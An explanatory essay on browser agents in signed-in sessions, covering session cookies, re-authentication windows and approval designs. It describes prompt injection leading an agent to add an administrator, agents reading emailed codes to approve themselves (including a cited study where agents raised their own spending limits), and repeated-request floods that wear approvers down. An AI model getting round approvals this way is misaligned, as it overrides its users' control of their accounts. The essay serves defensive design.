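# Browser agents in logged-in and recently re-authenticated web sessions

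## Logins, session cookies and recent re-authentication

A browser agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate a web browser on someone's behalf. The person describes a task in ordinary language, such as finding last month's invoice, and the agent opens pages, clicks and types until it finishes or gets stuck. Many useful tasks require a login, so the agent needs access to the user's accounts. In the two main designs, the agent works either in the user's own browser, where the user has already signed in, or in a remote browser on the provider's computers, where it pauses and hands control to the user for logins and other sensitive steps.

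Websites designed their access controls for people. A service usually asks for a password once and then keeps the browser signed in. Before a sensitive change, such as adding an administrator, it may ask for proof of identity again, and then it stops asking for a while. During that time, an agent in the same browser can make changes that it could not have made earlier. The designs differ in whether that extra permission still depends on anything a human does.

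### How a login becomes a cookie

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, treats each request independently. Suppose Ana, who owns her company's account with an online service, types her password and the server accepts it. When she opens the next page, nothing in HTTP connects that request with her login. The server connects them using a cookie, a short string that it gives to the browser and the browser sends back with later requests.

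*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) is the specification that browsers and servers are meant to follow when they set and return cookies. The IESG, the group that approves internet standards, approved it as a Proposed Standard on 2 December 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025). In the specification's example, the server's response includes the line `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The browser stores the string and sends it back in later requests to that site as `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The server uses the string, which holds no information about Ana, to look up a record it keeps of details such as her account name and login time. This stored state is the session, which lets the website treat a series of requests as coming from one signed-in user.

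Anyone who could guess the secret string in a session cookie could take over the session, so NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, requires a secret of at least 64 bits, made with an approved random generator. NIST accepts cookies as short-term secrets for the length of a session but does not count them as authenticators, its word for things that prove identity, such as passwords and security keys. A valid cookie shows that a request came from software holding the secret the server issued after a login, but the person who logged in may no longer be present.

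### Why every request carries the user's authority

A browser decides whether to attach a cookie mainly by where the request is going. It compares the host and path of the address with those stored with the cookie and, if the server marked the cookie as secure, also checks that the connection is secure. It doesn't need the user's approval, so a request from a link the user clicks and a request from a form a script submits can carry the same cookie.

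A server can give its cookie a SameSite attribute, which makes the browser withhold the cookie from many requests that begin on other sites. If the value is Strict, the browser withholds it from all of them. If the value is Lax, the browser still sends the cookie when the request only fetches a page into the main window, as an ordinary link does. The attribute does not distinguish between senders on the same site. Once the service's own page is open in a tab, a form submitted from that page to the service is a same-site request, and the browser includes the cookie under either value.

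Bingler and colleagues call this arrangement ambient authority. A request carries the user's authority because it comes from the user's browser, even if whoever chose the address has never seen the cookie. The address specifies what to act on, the cookie authorises the action, and the two can come from different parties. In cross-site request forgery, the best-known abuse, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another service, and the browser adds the visitor's cookie for that service. Security researchers class this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds one party's authority misuses it at another party's direction.

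### Asking again before a sensitive change

Because someone else can easily use a signed-in session, many services require users to prove their identity again before certain actions. This is called re-authentication. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, recommends it before a change of password or email address, and before transactions such as shipping a purchase to a new address. The recommendation is meant to protect against forged requests, stolen session identifiers and people who get a few minutes at someone else's browser. One of its examples is a user who logs in on a public computer and forgets to log out. The next person at the computer has the session but can't get past the extra prompt without the password.

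The code-hosting service GitHub guards actions that include adding members to an organisation and changing team roles. Its *Sudo mode* is named after a Unix command that runs another command with an administrator's powers. After the user authenticates, the session enters this mode and further sensitive actions go through without a prompt. The session's extra permission is its elevation, and the elevation window is the time this permission lasts.

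GLPI's *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)*, the developer documentation for an open-source package that organisations use to manage IT equipment and support requests, states that re-authentication never grants a right. It adds a condition to the ordinary check of what the account may do. An employee whose role does not allow appointing administrators still cannot appoint one after re-entering a password. Ana's role allows it because she owns the account, so the prompt is the only remaining barrier.

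A service could drop the window and require re-authentication every time. The usual objection is that somebody changing four settings in a row would have to prove their identity four times. NIST makes the same argument for having sessions at all. Constant requests for credentials push people towards workarounds, such as storing the credentials, and the use of a stored credential is no longer evidence that anyone has recently entered it.

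### The usual rule

Let $t$ be the present time on the server's clock, $t_{\text{auth}}$ the time of the last authentication and $W$ the length of the elevation window. For an account whose role allows the action, the service accepts a sensitive request if

$$\text{the session is valid at } t \quad\text{and}\quad t - t_{\text{auth}} \le W.$$

If the session is valid but too much time has passed, the service asks for proof of identity again.

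Sites can track recent re-authentication with little stored data. Laravel's *Password Confirmation*, a note on a feature of a popular web framework, describes a single timestamp in the user's session. GLPI stores the time the window ends, $t_{\text{auth}} + W$, and compares the clock with it, which has the same effect. It also saves the address and form data of the request that triggered the prompt, and uses them to replay that request once the user has passed the check. The saved data do not limit what other requests are allowed during the window.

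Often one company verifies the user's identity and another runs the service, so the second has to learn $t_{\text{auth}}$ from the first. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives the standard terms for access tokens, the strings an application uses to show that it has permission to use a service. `max_age` corresponds to $W$ and is the allowable time, in seconds, since the user last actively authenticated by responding to a prompt. `auth_time` records when the authentication took place. Software can renew an access token without changing `auth_time`, so renewal does not make an old login look recent.

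NIST warns that when a service requires re-authentication, the identity provider may send a new confirmation from a session that was still open, without the user having done anything. According to Auth0, a company that sells identity services, a service that only requests a new login prompt has no standard way to verify that one took place, but a service that uses the `max_age` parameter can confirm that the user authenticated within the stated interval.

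The rule uses only a session, a clock reading, a stored time and a constant. Even when these are all accurate, they don't show who sent the request or what the person intended when they authenticated. A password entered for one change therefore works for any other change that the service guards in the same way. Ana authenticated once, and the service applies the result to every sensitive request in her session for the next $W$ minutes.

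GLPI's developers concede that a malicious script in a page can use a re-authentication window that is already open. The script runs in the user's own browser, but it can't open a window itself because it doesn't have the password. Of the threats they list, this is the closest to an agent in a signed-in browser, except that the user invited the agent in.

### How a browser agent works

A browser agent works in a loop. Software captures the current page, as text or as a screenshot, and sends it to the language model together with the user's task. The model returns an action, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue", and the software executes it in the browser. The page then changes and the cycle repeats. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as common to web agents, whether they run in the user's browser or on a remote machine.

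When the loop executes a click, the browser sends an ordinary HTTP request with the cookie attached. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and that agents which drive a visual interface bypass the controls that services place on their APIs, the structured channels meant for programs. A program that connects through an API can receive its own token with a stated scope, whereas an agent in Ana's browser has Ana's session.

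The agent also crosses a boundary that browsers otherwise enforce between origins. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port. The same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading pages of another, so a recipe site in one tab cannot read the mail in the next. But an agent can read a page on one origin and then act on another. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) therefore describes the agent as a channel between origins.

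Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the task and the page both reach the model as input, and models do not reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from planted ones. An attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will read, such as a comment, a review or a shared document.

Injected text can look helpful. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a fake system note recommending another website "for a more complete analysis". In Hossen's scenario, a support engineer asks an agent to summarise a page about billing exports. A note on that page claims the work is blocked until someone clears an access review, and it recommends the default positive option on the next screen. Choosing that option gives a third party access to the account.

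### Ana's session at 10:07

Let $W$ be 30 minutes, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Ana logs in at 09:00 in her own browser. At 10:00 she enters her password again because the service asks for it when she wants to change the company's billing address. She then asks an agent in the same browser to fetch an invoice, and nothing else. At 10:07 the agent reaches the page for adding an administrator, fills in a name and submits the form.

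| Time | What happens | Session valid? | $t - t_{\text{auth}}$ | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ana logs in | Starts now | 0 min | Sets the cookie |
| 09:59 | Ana asks to change the billing address | Yes | 59 min | Asks for her password |
| 10:00 | Ana enters her password | Yes | 0 min | Opens the window, changes the address |
| 10:05 | The agent opens the list of invoices | Yes | Not checked | Shows the page |
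| 10:07 | The agent submits the new administrator | Yes | 7 min | Accepts |
| 10:31 | Someone or something sends another sensitive request | Yes | 31 min | Asks for her password |

A note beside the invoice may have claimed that the download needed a second administrator, or the model may have misread a menu. Either way, the check at 10:07 passes, because the cookie is valid and Ana authenticated seven minutes earlier, within the thirty-minute limit. The service is right that this is Ana's session, that her role allows the change, and that she authenticated recently, but she did so to change an address.

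The usual defences against forged requests do not help. As Hossen notes, the agent loads and submits the service's genuine form, so a check that ties the request to that form passes. But the prompt at 10:31 would stop an agent that had neither Ana's password nor another way to satisfy it.

That prompt might appear later than 10:31. GLPI does not extend its window when the user is active, but GitHub resets the timer after any sensitive action during the window. If Ana's service worked like GitHub's, the agent's own request at 10:07 would move the end of the window from 10:30 to 10:37, and another at 10:36 would move it to 11:06. A series of such requests, each within $W$ of the one before, could keep the session elevated without Ana touching the keyboard again.

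## What it takes for elevation to depend on a human act

If Ana had not entered her password at 10:00, the service would have refused to add the new administrator at 10:07, so the change depended loosely on a human act. But the same password entry would have allowed any other guarded change before 10:30. This dependence protects her only if each sensitive change requires an act that she performs specifically for that change.

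The definition also has to hold when the agent misbehaves. Elevation depends on a human act if, whatever the agent does, the service carries out a sensitive action only after the account holder has performed an act that meets four conditions:

1. Only the person can produce the act.
2. The person sees truly what the act allows.
3. The act covers one action.
4. The act works once, and it expires.

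An action here means a complete description, such as "add Ben Ortiz as an administrator of this account", rather than a class of actions, such as "change the account settings".

A service can enforce part of this from its own records. Suppose it stores each approval $a$ with the action it covers, $x_a$, and an expiry time, $e_a$. When a request for action $x$ arrives at time $t$, the service executes it only if it holds an approval for which

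$$x_a = x, \qquad t \le e_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \text{ is unused}.$$

The usual rule, $t - t_{\text{auth}} \le W$, does not include the requested action $x$. Adding $x$ limits each approval to one action and one use. The formula still does not show who produced the approval or what was on the screen at the time. Those depend on where the approval comes from and which software draws the prompt.

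### Four ways an approval can fail

Suppose the service emails Ana a six-digit code before it accepts a new administrator, and her mailbox is open in another tab. The agent opens the message, copies the code and submits it. According to NIST, a secret sent over a separate channel is meant to verify possession of the device that receives it, but an agent that can read the mailbox passes that check without Ana doing anything. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to the mailbox that received such codes, and most of the models they tested sometimes used a code to raise their own spending limit, with no attacker involved. Because a code the agent can read is no evidence of a human act, the service must require something that only the person can produce.

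Moving the approval to the user's phone prevents the agent from pressing "Approve" itself. But if the agent also writes the prompt, the phone may show "Download the October invoice?" when the pending request would add an administrator. Only the user can approve the request, but the service then does something they never agreed to. The prompt must therefore state what approval will actually allow, in wording taken from the request itself.

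Each human act has to authorize only one action, because an accurate prompt doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose the service asks Ana at 10:00 to touch a security key so that she can change the billing address. Her touch also unlocks every other guarded setting for thirty minutes, and at 10:07 the agent uses that access to add someone to the account. If the prompt had said "This unlocks all account settings for 30 minutes", Ana would have known what she was allowing, but the agent could still have added anyone. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be linked to both, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

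Even an approval for one exact action can cause harm if it can be used twice. For example, Ana approves Ben as an administrator on Monday and removes him on Thursday, when he leaves the company. On Friday the agent submits the Monday approval again, and because it matches the request exactly, Ben regains administrator access. To prevent this, the service has to mark an approval as used in the same step in which it accepts it. If it checks first and marks later, two copies that arrive together can both be accepted. The approval also needs an expiry time, because one left unused since March may no longer reflect what Ana wants in November.

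### When a factor is independent of the agent

Kodathala and colleagues argue that where authentication factors are located matters more than how many there are. Security people usually count the factors, which can be something you know, something you have, or something you are. But a password and a one-time code typed into the same phishing page are a single factor against that phisher, who gets both from one position.

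To apply this to agents, they first list everything the agent can reach, including its memory, its tools, every surface it reads or writes, the computer it runs on and any credential stored there. They then consider three parts of an approval: the prompt the person sees, the person's response, and the service's check. Six weaknesses can let an agent get past the approval.

| Term | What the agent can do | Example in Ana's account |
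|---|---|---|
| Readable | Observe an accepted response, or reconstruct one | It reads the emailed code |
| Forgeable | Compute an accepted response without the person | It has the secret behind Ana's authenticator app and generates the codes itself |
| Answerable | Reply on the channel that carries the response | It clicks "Yes, it's me" in the page |
| Overlayable | Influence what the prompt shows, other than by choosing the action | It writes the sentence on Ana's phone |
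| Substitutable | Use the approval of one action for a different one | It spends Ben's approval on a stranger |
| Replayable | Get two executions from one approval, or use it in another session | It adds Ben again after Ana has removed him |

A prompt may contain the agent's own explanation and still not count as overlayable, provided the explanation sits in a region labelled as untrusted.

An approval mechanism gives an *agent-independent effect factor* if an action that an honest user hasn't approved has only a negligible chance of executing, even when an attacker with any feasible amount of computing power controls everything within the agent's reach. An action counts as approved if the user approved exactly that action or signed a grant whose limits it satisfies. Kodathala and colleagues call a mechanism with any of the six weaknesses single-factor with respect to the agent, however many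 steps the person completes.

The six terms map closely onto the four conditions. If the agent can read, forge or answer an approval, someone other than Ana can produce it. An overlay makes the prompt false, substitution applies an approval to an action it did not cover, and replay uses an approval again. Expiry is not among the six, but Kodathala and colleagues require it separately. The main difference is that they allow grants, which matters when a person approves a whole task in advance.

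The definition depends on what the agent can reach, so the same authentication method can meet it in one setup and fail in another. An authenticator app meets it on a phone the agent can't access, but may not on the laptop where the agent works. The agent can also reach a text message that the phone copies to a messaging window on that laptop.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove a limit on how far better software on Ana's own computer can help. Suppose everything that passes between the person and the service goes through a computer the agent controls, and the person and the service share no secret beforehand. Then no protocol can both accept the person's real approvals and reject all the agent's false ones. The agent sees whatever reaches the person, so it can work out what the person would send to approve a request and send that itself. A device beyond the agent's control can get around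 this limit, but only if it either shows the person something the agent can't read or takes an input from the person that the agent can't fake. The service must also have a protected channel to or from the device, so that the agent can't impersonate it.

The proof assumes an agent that has taken over the whole computer. Many browser agents can operate only web pages and may be unable to operate a dialog drawn by the operating system. So the theorem doesn't rule out useful approvals on Ana's laptop, but it does show that they are only as reliable as the barrier between the agent and the rest of the machine.

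### What a touch on a security key proves

Passkeys and security keys come closest to a standard way for websites to require a human act. The specification behind them is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the body that standardises web technology. W3C published the Level 4 draft on 15 September 2026, three weeks after Level 3 became a full Recommendation.

The authenticator is the device that holds the key, such as a phone, a chip in a laptop or a small USB key. When Ana registers it, the authenticator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the service the public one. At each later check, the service sends a challenge, normally a string of random bytes. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the website's origin and some data of its own, and the service verifies the signature with the public key. Including the origin stops a lookalike site from using the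 signature on the genuine site, but it doesn't help at 10:07, when the agent is on the genuine site itself.

The authenticator's own data contains two flags about the person. One of them, *user presence*, records whether someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. Anyone's touch is enough, because the test involves neither a biometric nor a PIN.

*User verification* records that the authenticator also checked the person locally, for example with a fingerprint or a touch plus a PIN. The service receives confirmation that the check succeeded, but not who the person is. If verification succeeds twice with the same credential, W3C treats that as evidence of the same user, but warns that the same user might not be the same human being. For example, two colleagues may know the same PIN or may both have enrolled a fingerprint on a shared laptop.

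Neither flag describes the action. W3C defines user consent as agreement with what one is being asked, including reading and understanding the prompt, and a touch can only indicate that consent. A service could derive the challenge from the exact action, making the signature valid only for that action. But Kodathala and colleagues stress that the authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, so Ana sees only what the page shows. If the authenticator has no screen, W3C leaves the prompts to the computer it is plugged into. The prompt in the specification's sample login shows account information and the website asking for the key. It would look the same whether Ana was approving a new billing address or a new administrator.

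For this reason, Breckenridge and colleagues rate an ordinary screenless security key as insufficient even for an honest user. The device has a physical button that software can't press and a private key that nobody can extract. Ana's press reliably signals her approval, but an agent that controls the display can choose what she is approving.

A click in the page is much weaker evidence of a human act, because the agent routinely produces clicks and keystrokes. A tap on a phone's touchscreen is also weak evidence if software on the phone can use its accessibility functions, which let one app perform taps, gestures and text entry in another. A hardware button or fingerprint sensor provides stronger evidence because its signal goes to protected hardware, where ordinary software can't simulate it. But W3C also allows authenticators that run entirely in software on a general-purpose computer.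 The reliability of their user-presence flag depends on how well that software is isolated from the agent.

Services want such steps to establish what NIST's *Glossary* calls *authentication intent*, which means confirming that a person intends to authenticate by requiring them to intervene, as a countermeasure against malware on their device. The *Glossary* notes that some authenticators need a separate step for this, such as pressing a button, while entering a one-time code establishes intent by itself. That was reasonable when a person had to read the code and type it in, but an agent that can open the mailbox where the code arrives can do both.

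The weakest method the service accepts also matters, because the agent can choose it. If the page asking for Ana's security key also has a link marked "Email me a code instead", an agent that reads her mail can get past the page without the key. Such alternatives are common. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026), a census of the 100,000 most popular websites, found that services mostly offer passkeys in addition to passwords and older second factors.

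### Hard cases

**Ana re-authenticates for one purpose and the agent acts within the window.** Her touch was real, and the prompt about the billing address was true. Adding the new administrator still fails the test, because her touch authorized more than the address change. Shortening the window $W$ makes the accident less likely but does not fix the problem. With a one-minute window, an agent that submits the form ten seconds after Ana's touch still succeeds, and an agent that watches the page can wait for her touch.

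**The agent causes the prompt, and Ana touches the key from habit.** At 10:31, after the re-authentication window has closed, the agent tries another change and Ana's security key starts to blink. She has touched it several times that morning and touches it again. If the screen says only "Confirm it's you", she has not seen what the touch allows, so the test fails.

Suppose instead that Ana's phone shows "Add Carla Mendes as an administrator", in text the agent can't influence, and the approval covers only that. All four conditions now hold, even if Ana approves without reading. The definition doesn't require attention because a service can't verify that someone has read a sentence. Breckenridge and colleagues also leave careless approval outside their guarantee, as a question of human factors that their model doesn't cover. The definition establishes only that the change could not have happened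 without Ana, not that she thought about it.

That leaves a weakness an agent can exploit by asking again and again. Kodathala and colleagues want services to limit how often an agent can ask, merge duplicate requests and lock out an agent after repeated refusals. In their simulations, floods of requests still ended in an approval 45% to 60% of the time with such limits on. The approver was a computer model with assumed error rates, so the figures don't estimate how real people behave, but they do make it hard to argue that a well-built prompt is enough by itself.

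**The agent enters a one-time code from Ana's mailbox.** No human act took place. If Ana instead keeps her mail away from the agent, reads the code on her phone and types it into the page herself, only she can supply the code, and elevation depends on her act. But an ordinary code does not describe what it unlocks. If the agent started the request, Ana may believe she is confirming the invoice download while the code completes something else.

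**Ana approves a whole task in advance.** Whether each change depends on her is then partly a matter of how precisely she describes the task. She might approve a list on her phone: add Ben, add Carla, change the billing address to the new office. If the service receives that list and crosses off each entry as it executes it, her one touch has given three separate approvals, and each change depends on her. If she instead approves "give access to whoever needs it", the agent chooses the names.

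Many useful permissions lie between those two. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a *mandate*, which the person signs with a passkey. It lists the services and actions open to an agent, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The design, which Ganesan has not yet fully built, is for agents with their own credentials. Every request carries one flag for whether the agent is acting within its mandate and another for whether a human approved that specific action. Keeping the flags separate is sensible because an agent can act within its mandate when no human is there to approve the action.

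Kodathala and colleagues would accept a grant as a form of approval if it limits the number of uses and fixes every argument except those the signed text explicitly leaves open within a bound. Permission to pay one supplier up to €200, five times this week, would qualify. By the four conditions, only the grant's limits depend on Ana, not the individual payments within them. The four conditions are stricter, and they are the right standard for elevation because the agent still makes choices within a grant, and text on a page can influence those choices. A €200 limit keeps the loss from a bad choice small. It is hard to think of a comparable limit for adding an administrator, who can change everything else in the account.

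### Does delegation make the agent's act Ana's own?

One might object that all this ignores how people normally get things done. Directors don't sign every letter that leaves the company, and an assistant who books a flight on the director's instructions has booked it for the director. Spelled out for Ana, the argument runs:

1. When a person authorises someone to act for them, whatever the helper does within that authority counts as the person's own act.
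2. Ana authorised the browser agent by giving it a task in a browser where she was signed in and had just re-authenticated.
3. The agent added the administrator while working on that task, using the access she had given it.
4. Adding the administrator was therefore Ana's act.
5. Ana is human, so the elevated action depended on a human act.

The opening premise is sound, but the argument then substitutes access for authority. Ana's session let the agent do anything her role allowed, but she had authorized it only to fetch an invoice.

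A defender can repair the argument by appealing to implied authority, the idea that whoever assigns a task also authorises the steps it requires. People do rely on this, and most would not want an agent that asks permission to open a menu. But here the model decides which steps the task requires, partly on the basis of pages that other people wrote. If a planted note claims that the download needs a second administrator and the model believes it, implied authority extends to adding one, and whoever wrote the note has in effect decided what Ana authorised.

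Even if law or custom makes Ana answerable for everything her agent does, that only settles who bears the consequences, not whether the change needed anything from her. At 10:07, Ana could submit the form herself, she could tell the agent to submit it, or the agent could submit it because it followed instructions in a stranger's note. In all three cases, the service receives the same cookie and the same recent authentication time, and it accepts the form. Holding Ana answerable doesn't give her any power to stop the third case.

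Delegation also weakens the evidence of who approved an action. Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish a weak guarantee, which holds if the person is honest, from a strong one, which holds even if the person tries to hand approval over to the agent. Where only the weak guarantee holds, the person can give the agent the means to approve, such as an exported key. The resulting proof no longer shows who approved, so an arrangement meant to make every act Ana's own lets her disown any of them by blaming the agent. The strong guarantee needs a key that even its owner can't extract, and evidence of this that the service can check. If the device has a physical button, someone could still build a gadget to press it, but would then struggle to claim that the agent had acted unaided.

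The objection holds for ordinary actions that the task names. Ana asked for an invoice, so she authorised opening the list and downloading the file, and asking her to touch a key for each would only annoy her. The objection holds in part for a sensitive action that she names exactly. If she tells the agent to add Ben Ortiz as an administrator, she has authorised that change. But the service has no evidence of this, because her instruction went to the agent, and an agent acting on a planted note would send the same request. The service can verify her authorisation only if she also approves Ben's name through a channel the agent can't write to.

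The objection fails when the task neither names nor plainly includes a sensitive action, most clearly when that action gives someone else power over the account. Ana entered her password at 10:00, which made it possible to add an administrator at 10:07, and the agent was in the account because she had asked for an invoice. But she never decided to give that administrator access.

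## Agents that work in the user's own browser

The agent that added an administrator at 10:07 worked in the browser where Ana had already signed in, so the service treated its requests as hers even though the agent never had her password. Google builds this shared-session design into Chrome, Anthropic and OpenAI offer it as Chrome extensions, and Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Edge have their own versions. The companies revise these products often and do not date most of their help pages, so the descriptions here are as of late 2026 unless otherwise dated.

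### The model in the cloud, the page on the laptop

The language model runs on the provider's servers, while the browser runs on the user's computer. Auto browse, a Chrome feature that Google announced on 28 January 2026, works this way and uses Google's Gemini model to carry out multi-step tasks (9to5Google, 2026). Perplexity's Comet has the same division, according to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), an essay comparing nine products. Perplexity's servers plan the task, and an extension on the user's computer operates the browser.

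Suppose the model receives a capture of the invoice page and returns an instruction to click "Download". The browser or extension performs the click in a tab on Ana's computer. Her browser sends the request to the service from her network address, with its cookies for that site, and the service replies to her browser. The provider's servers never contact the service in this exchange, so they don't need a copy of the cookies.

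An extension needs broad permissions to click and type in Ana's tabs. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the ones its extension requests, including `scripting` to read the text of pages, `tabs` to open and close tabs, and `debugger` to click, type and take screenshots. Chrome's debugger interface is meant for developers to inspect and operate a page while they test it. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar request, which may include access to the page debugger and permission to read and change all the user's data on all websites. OpenAI adds that its own confirmations and site lists still apply. Once Ana accepts the installation prompt, Chrome has granted the extension nearly everything, so she depends mostly on OpenAI's software to restrain the agent.

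The agent uses the cookies in the user's browser. If Ana has signed in to her mail, her bank and the company's account, her browser sends the matching cookie whenever the agent opens one of those sites. Both extensions put the agent's tabs in a tab group, which Anthropic explains as a way to tell them from personal browsing, but the group shares cookies with the other tabs in the same Chrome profile. A profile holds one user's sign-ins, settings and extensions, and each profile has its own cookies. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* therefore recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts.

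The user and the agent can also share a session while both are working. Suppose Ana gives the agent its task at 09:55, and it starts looking for the invoice in a background tab. At 10:00 she enters her password in another tab to change the billing address. Both tabs send the same session cookie, so entering her password gives the agent's requests the same elevated access as her own. She hasn't deliberately handed the elevated session to the agent, and she may have forgotten that it is running.

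Shapira and colleagues sort web agents by what they inherit from the user. Extension-based agents get the user's open tabs, active sessions and the permissions the user has given to particular sites, such as a meeting site's access to the camera. Local clean-browser agents start a new browser on the same computer without the user's cookies or saved credentials, though they can still reach local files and can log in during a task. Remote isolated agents get neither the browser state nor the files. Some remote agents let the user log in during a session and keep that login for later. Shapira and colleagues call these semi-stateful. Auto browse is part of Chrome itself, but it belongs with the extension-based agents because of what it inherits.

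### How Chrome restrains its own agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Chrome's security team on 8 December 2025, is the fullest public account of safeguards in a shared-session browser. Parker treats prompt injection as the primary new threat and describes several defences, some of which follow fixed rules and others of which rely on a model's judgment.

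The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each action, has to read web pages, so text on a page can mislead it. Google trains it on known attacks and marks instructions so that the planner is much more likely to follow the user's than the page's. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before Chrome executes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

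This works well for Ana's case. A note beside the invoice might lead the planner to treat a second administrator as necessary for the download, but the critic doesn't receive the note. It compares a request for an invoice with a proposal to add an administrator, and the mismatch is a good reason to reject the proposal. The critic's success depends on how much the metadata reveals, which Parker does not specify. It could easily reject "Submit the new-administrator form", but "click Continue" could be part of almost any task. It would also have more trouble with a vaguer request, such as "sort out access to our billing", because adding an administrator might look like part of that task.

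Another defence limits where the agent can go. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into two sets:

- From *read-only* origins, the agent may take in content.
- On *read-writable* origins, it may also click and type.

If a page embeds a frame from an origin outside both sets, Chrome keeps that frame's content from the model. The gating function isn't exposed to untrusted web content either, so a page can't directly influence its decisions. Before the planner opens a new origin, a variant of the critic checks the origin's relevance. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data to whoever runs the site. The first release tracked only the read-writable set.

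While an agent fetches an invoice for Ana, origin sets could keep it out of her other accounts, such as her bank. They can't keep it off the service's administrator page if that page is on the same origin as the invoices, as it would be on many services. The agent needs to click on that origin to download the file, so the whole origin has to be writable.

Parker also describes three points at which Chrome checks with the user. Chrome compares site addresses against a list and asks before the agent enters certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and the model never gets direct access to the password. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user finish the step. This last check is less predictable than matching an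 address against a list, because Chrome's software must first recognise that the step is consequential.

Another classifier checks every page the agent sees for injected instructions while the planner is working, and blocks actions it traces to them. Google tests all these layers with automated attacks on purpose-built sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

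### What Google has changed since December 2025

At the January launch, 9to5Google reported that the user still had to press the button that buys an item or publishes a post. By 4 August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic and the origin limits as working parts of auto browse. The user's browsing history in Chrome now also labels background pages that the agent opened. Berschadski says the agent stops for approval when finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email, but does not mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces the fuller design.

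The list of confirmations has grown. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and starts the task. Gemini may then ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to ask" for confirmation before actions that include sending communications, modifying the user's data and submitting web forms. What happened at 10:07 was a form submission, so Ana might well see a prompt, though Google doesn't promise one. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, including buying something without permission, and holds the user responsible for them.

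Google has also combined the two main designs in one product. Since August, Gemini Spark, its agent for tasks across apps and websites, has been able to use the user's local Chrome. It can reach every site the user has signed in to there, but the computer has to stay awake. If the computer becomes unavailable, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where it stops if a site requires a login. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends only the local browsing, and Gemini may then continue by other means, including the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box.

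### Claude, OpenAI's extension, Comet and Edge

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in the older side panel, asks the user to approve a plan before it starts. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude works without stopping unless a safety check finds a problem. The third mode skips all approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the automatic mode's safety check, similar to Chrome's critic, compares actions with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match.

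On some sites, Claude asks the user to approve every action. The user can allow a single action or always allow actions on that site. The second choice lasts until the user revokes it, but Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including "modifying permissions settings". This rule comes closest to Ana's problem of all the published rules in this group of products, because making someone an administrator changes that person's permissions.

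Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about some of these limits, though. The permissions guide says sensitive actions require explicit approval in every mode, but it also says Claude never pauses to ask in the third mode. The guide prohibits purchases, while Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks before making one. The safety page says Claude will ask for permission on financial sites, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists banking and investment platforms among the categories blocked by default, along with adult and pirated content.

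The advice about work accounts is also hard to follow. Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, recommends the extension for "admin consoles, and invoice systems", which is where Ana uses hers, but the safety page strongly advises against using it to access work accounts with sensitive company data.

Before OpenAI's extension interacts with a new host, such as example.com, the user can allow that host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Another setting, which OpenAI labels as an elevated risk, turns off this prompt for all websites. Like Chrome's origin sets, permission for a host doesn't distinguish between its pages. If Ana lets the agent fetch invoices from the service, she also lets it open the administrator page there. OpenAI's Chrome Web Store listing also promises that the agent always asks before sensitive actions. Its help page on site tools gives sharing personal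 information and making purchases as examples, but it is unclear whether adding an administrator would count.

Comet gives companies a blunter control. Morales explains in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* that an organisation can require consent for each action or enable an "Always Allow" option that removes the consent request. It can also set a domain to browser control, read only or no access. A read-only setting on the service's domain would have prevented the change at 10:07, because the agent could have viewed the account but not submitted anything. It would probably also have prevented the download, if that required a click. Domain settings override the general setting, so a company that has switched the assistant off can still leave it in control of a domain by mistake. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the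 browser* that browser control in Comet has also required paid credits since September 2026.

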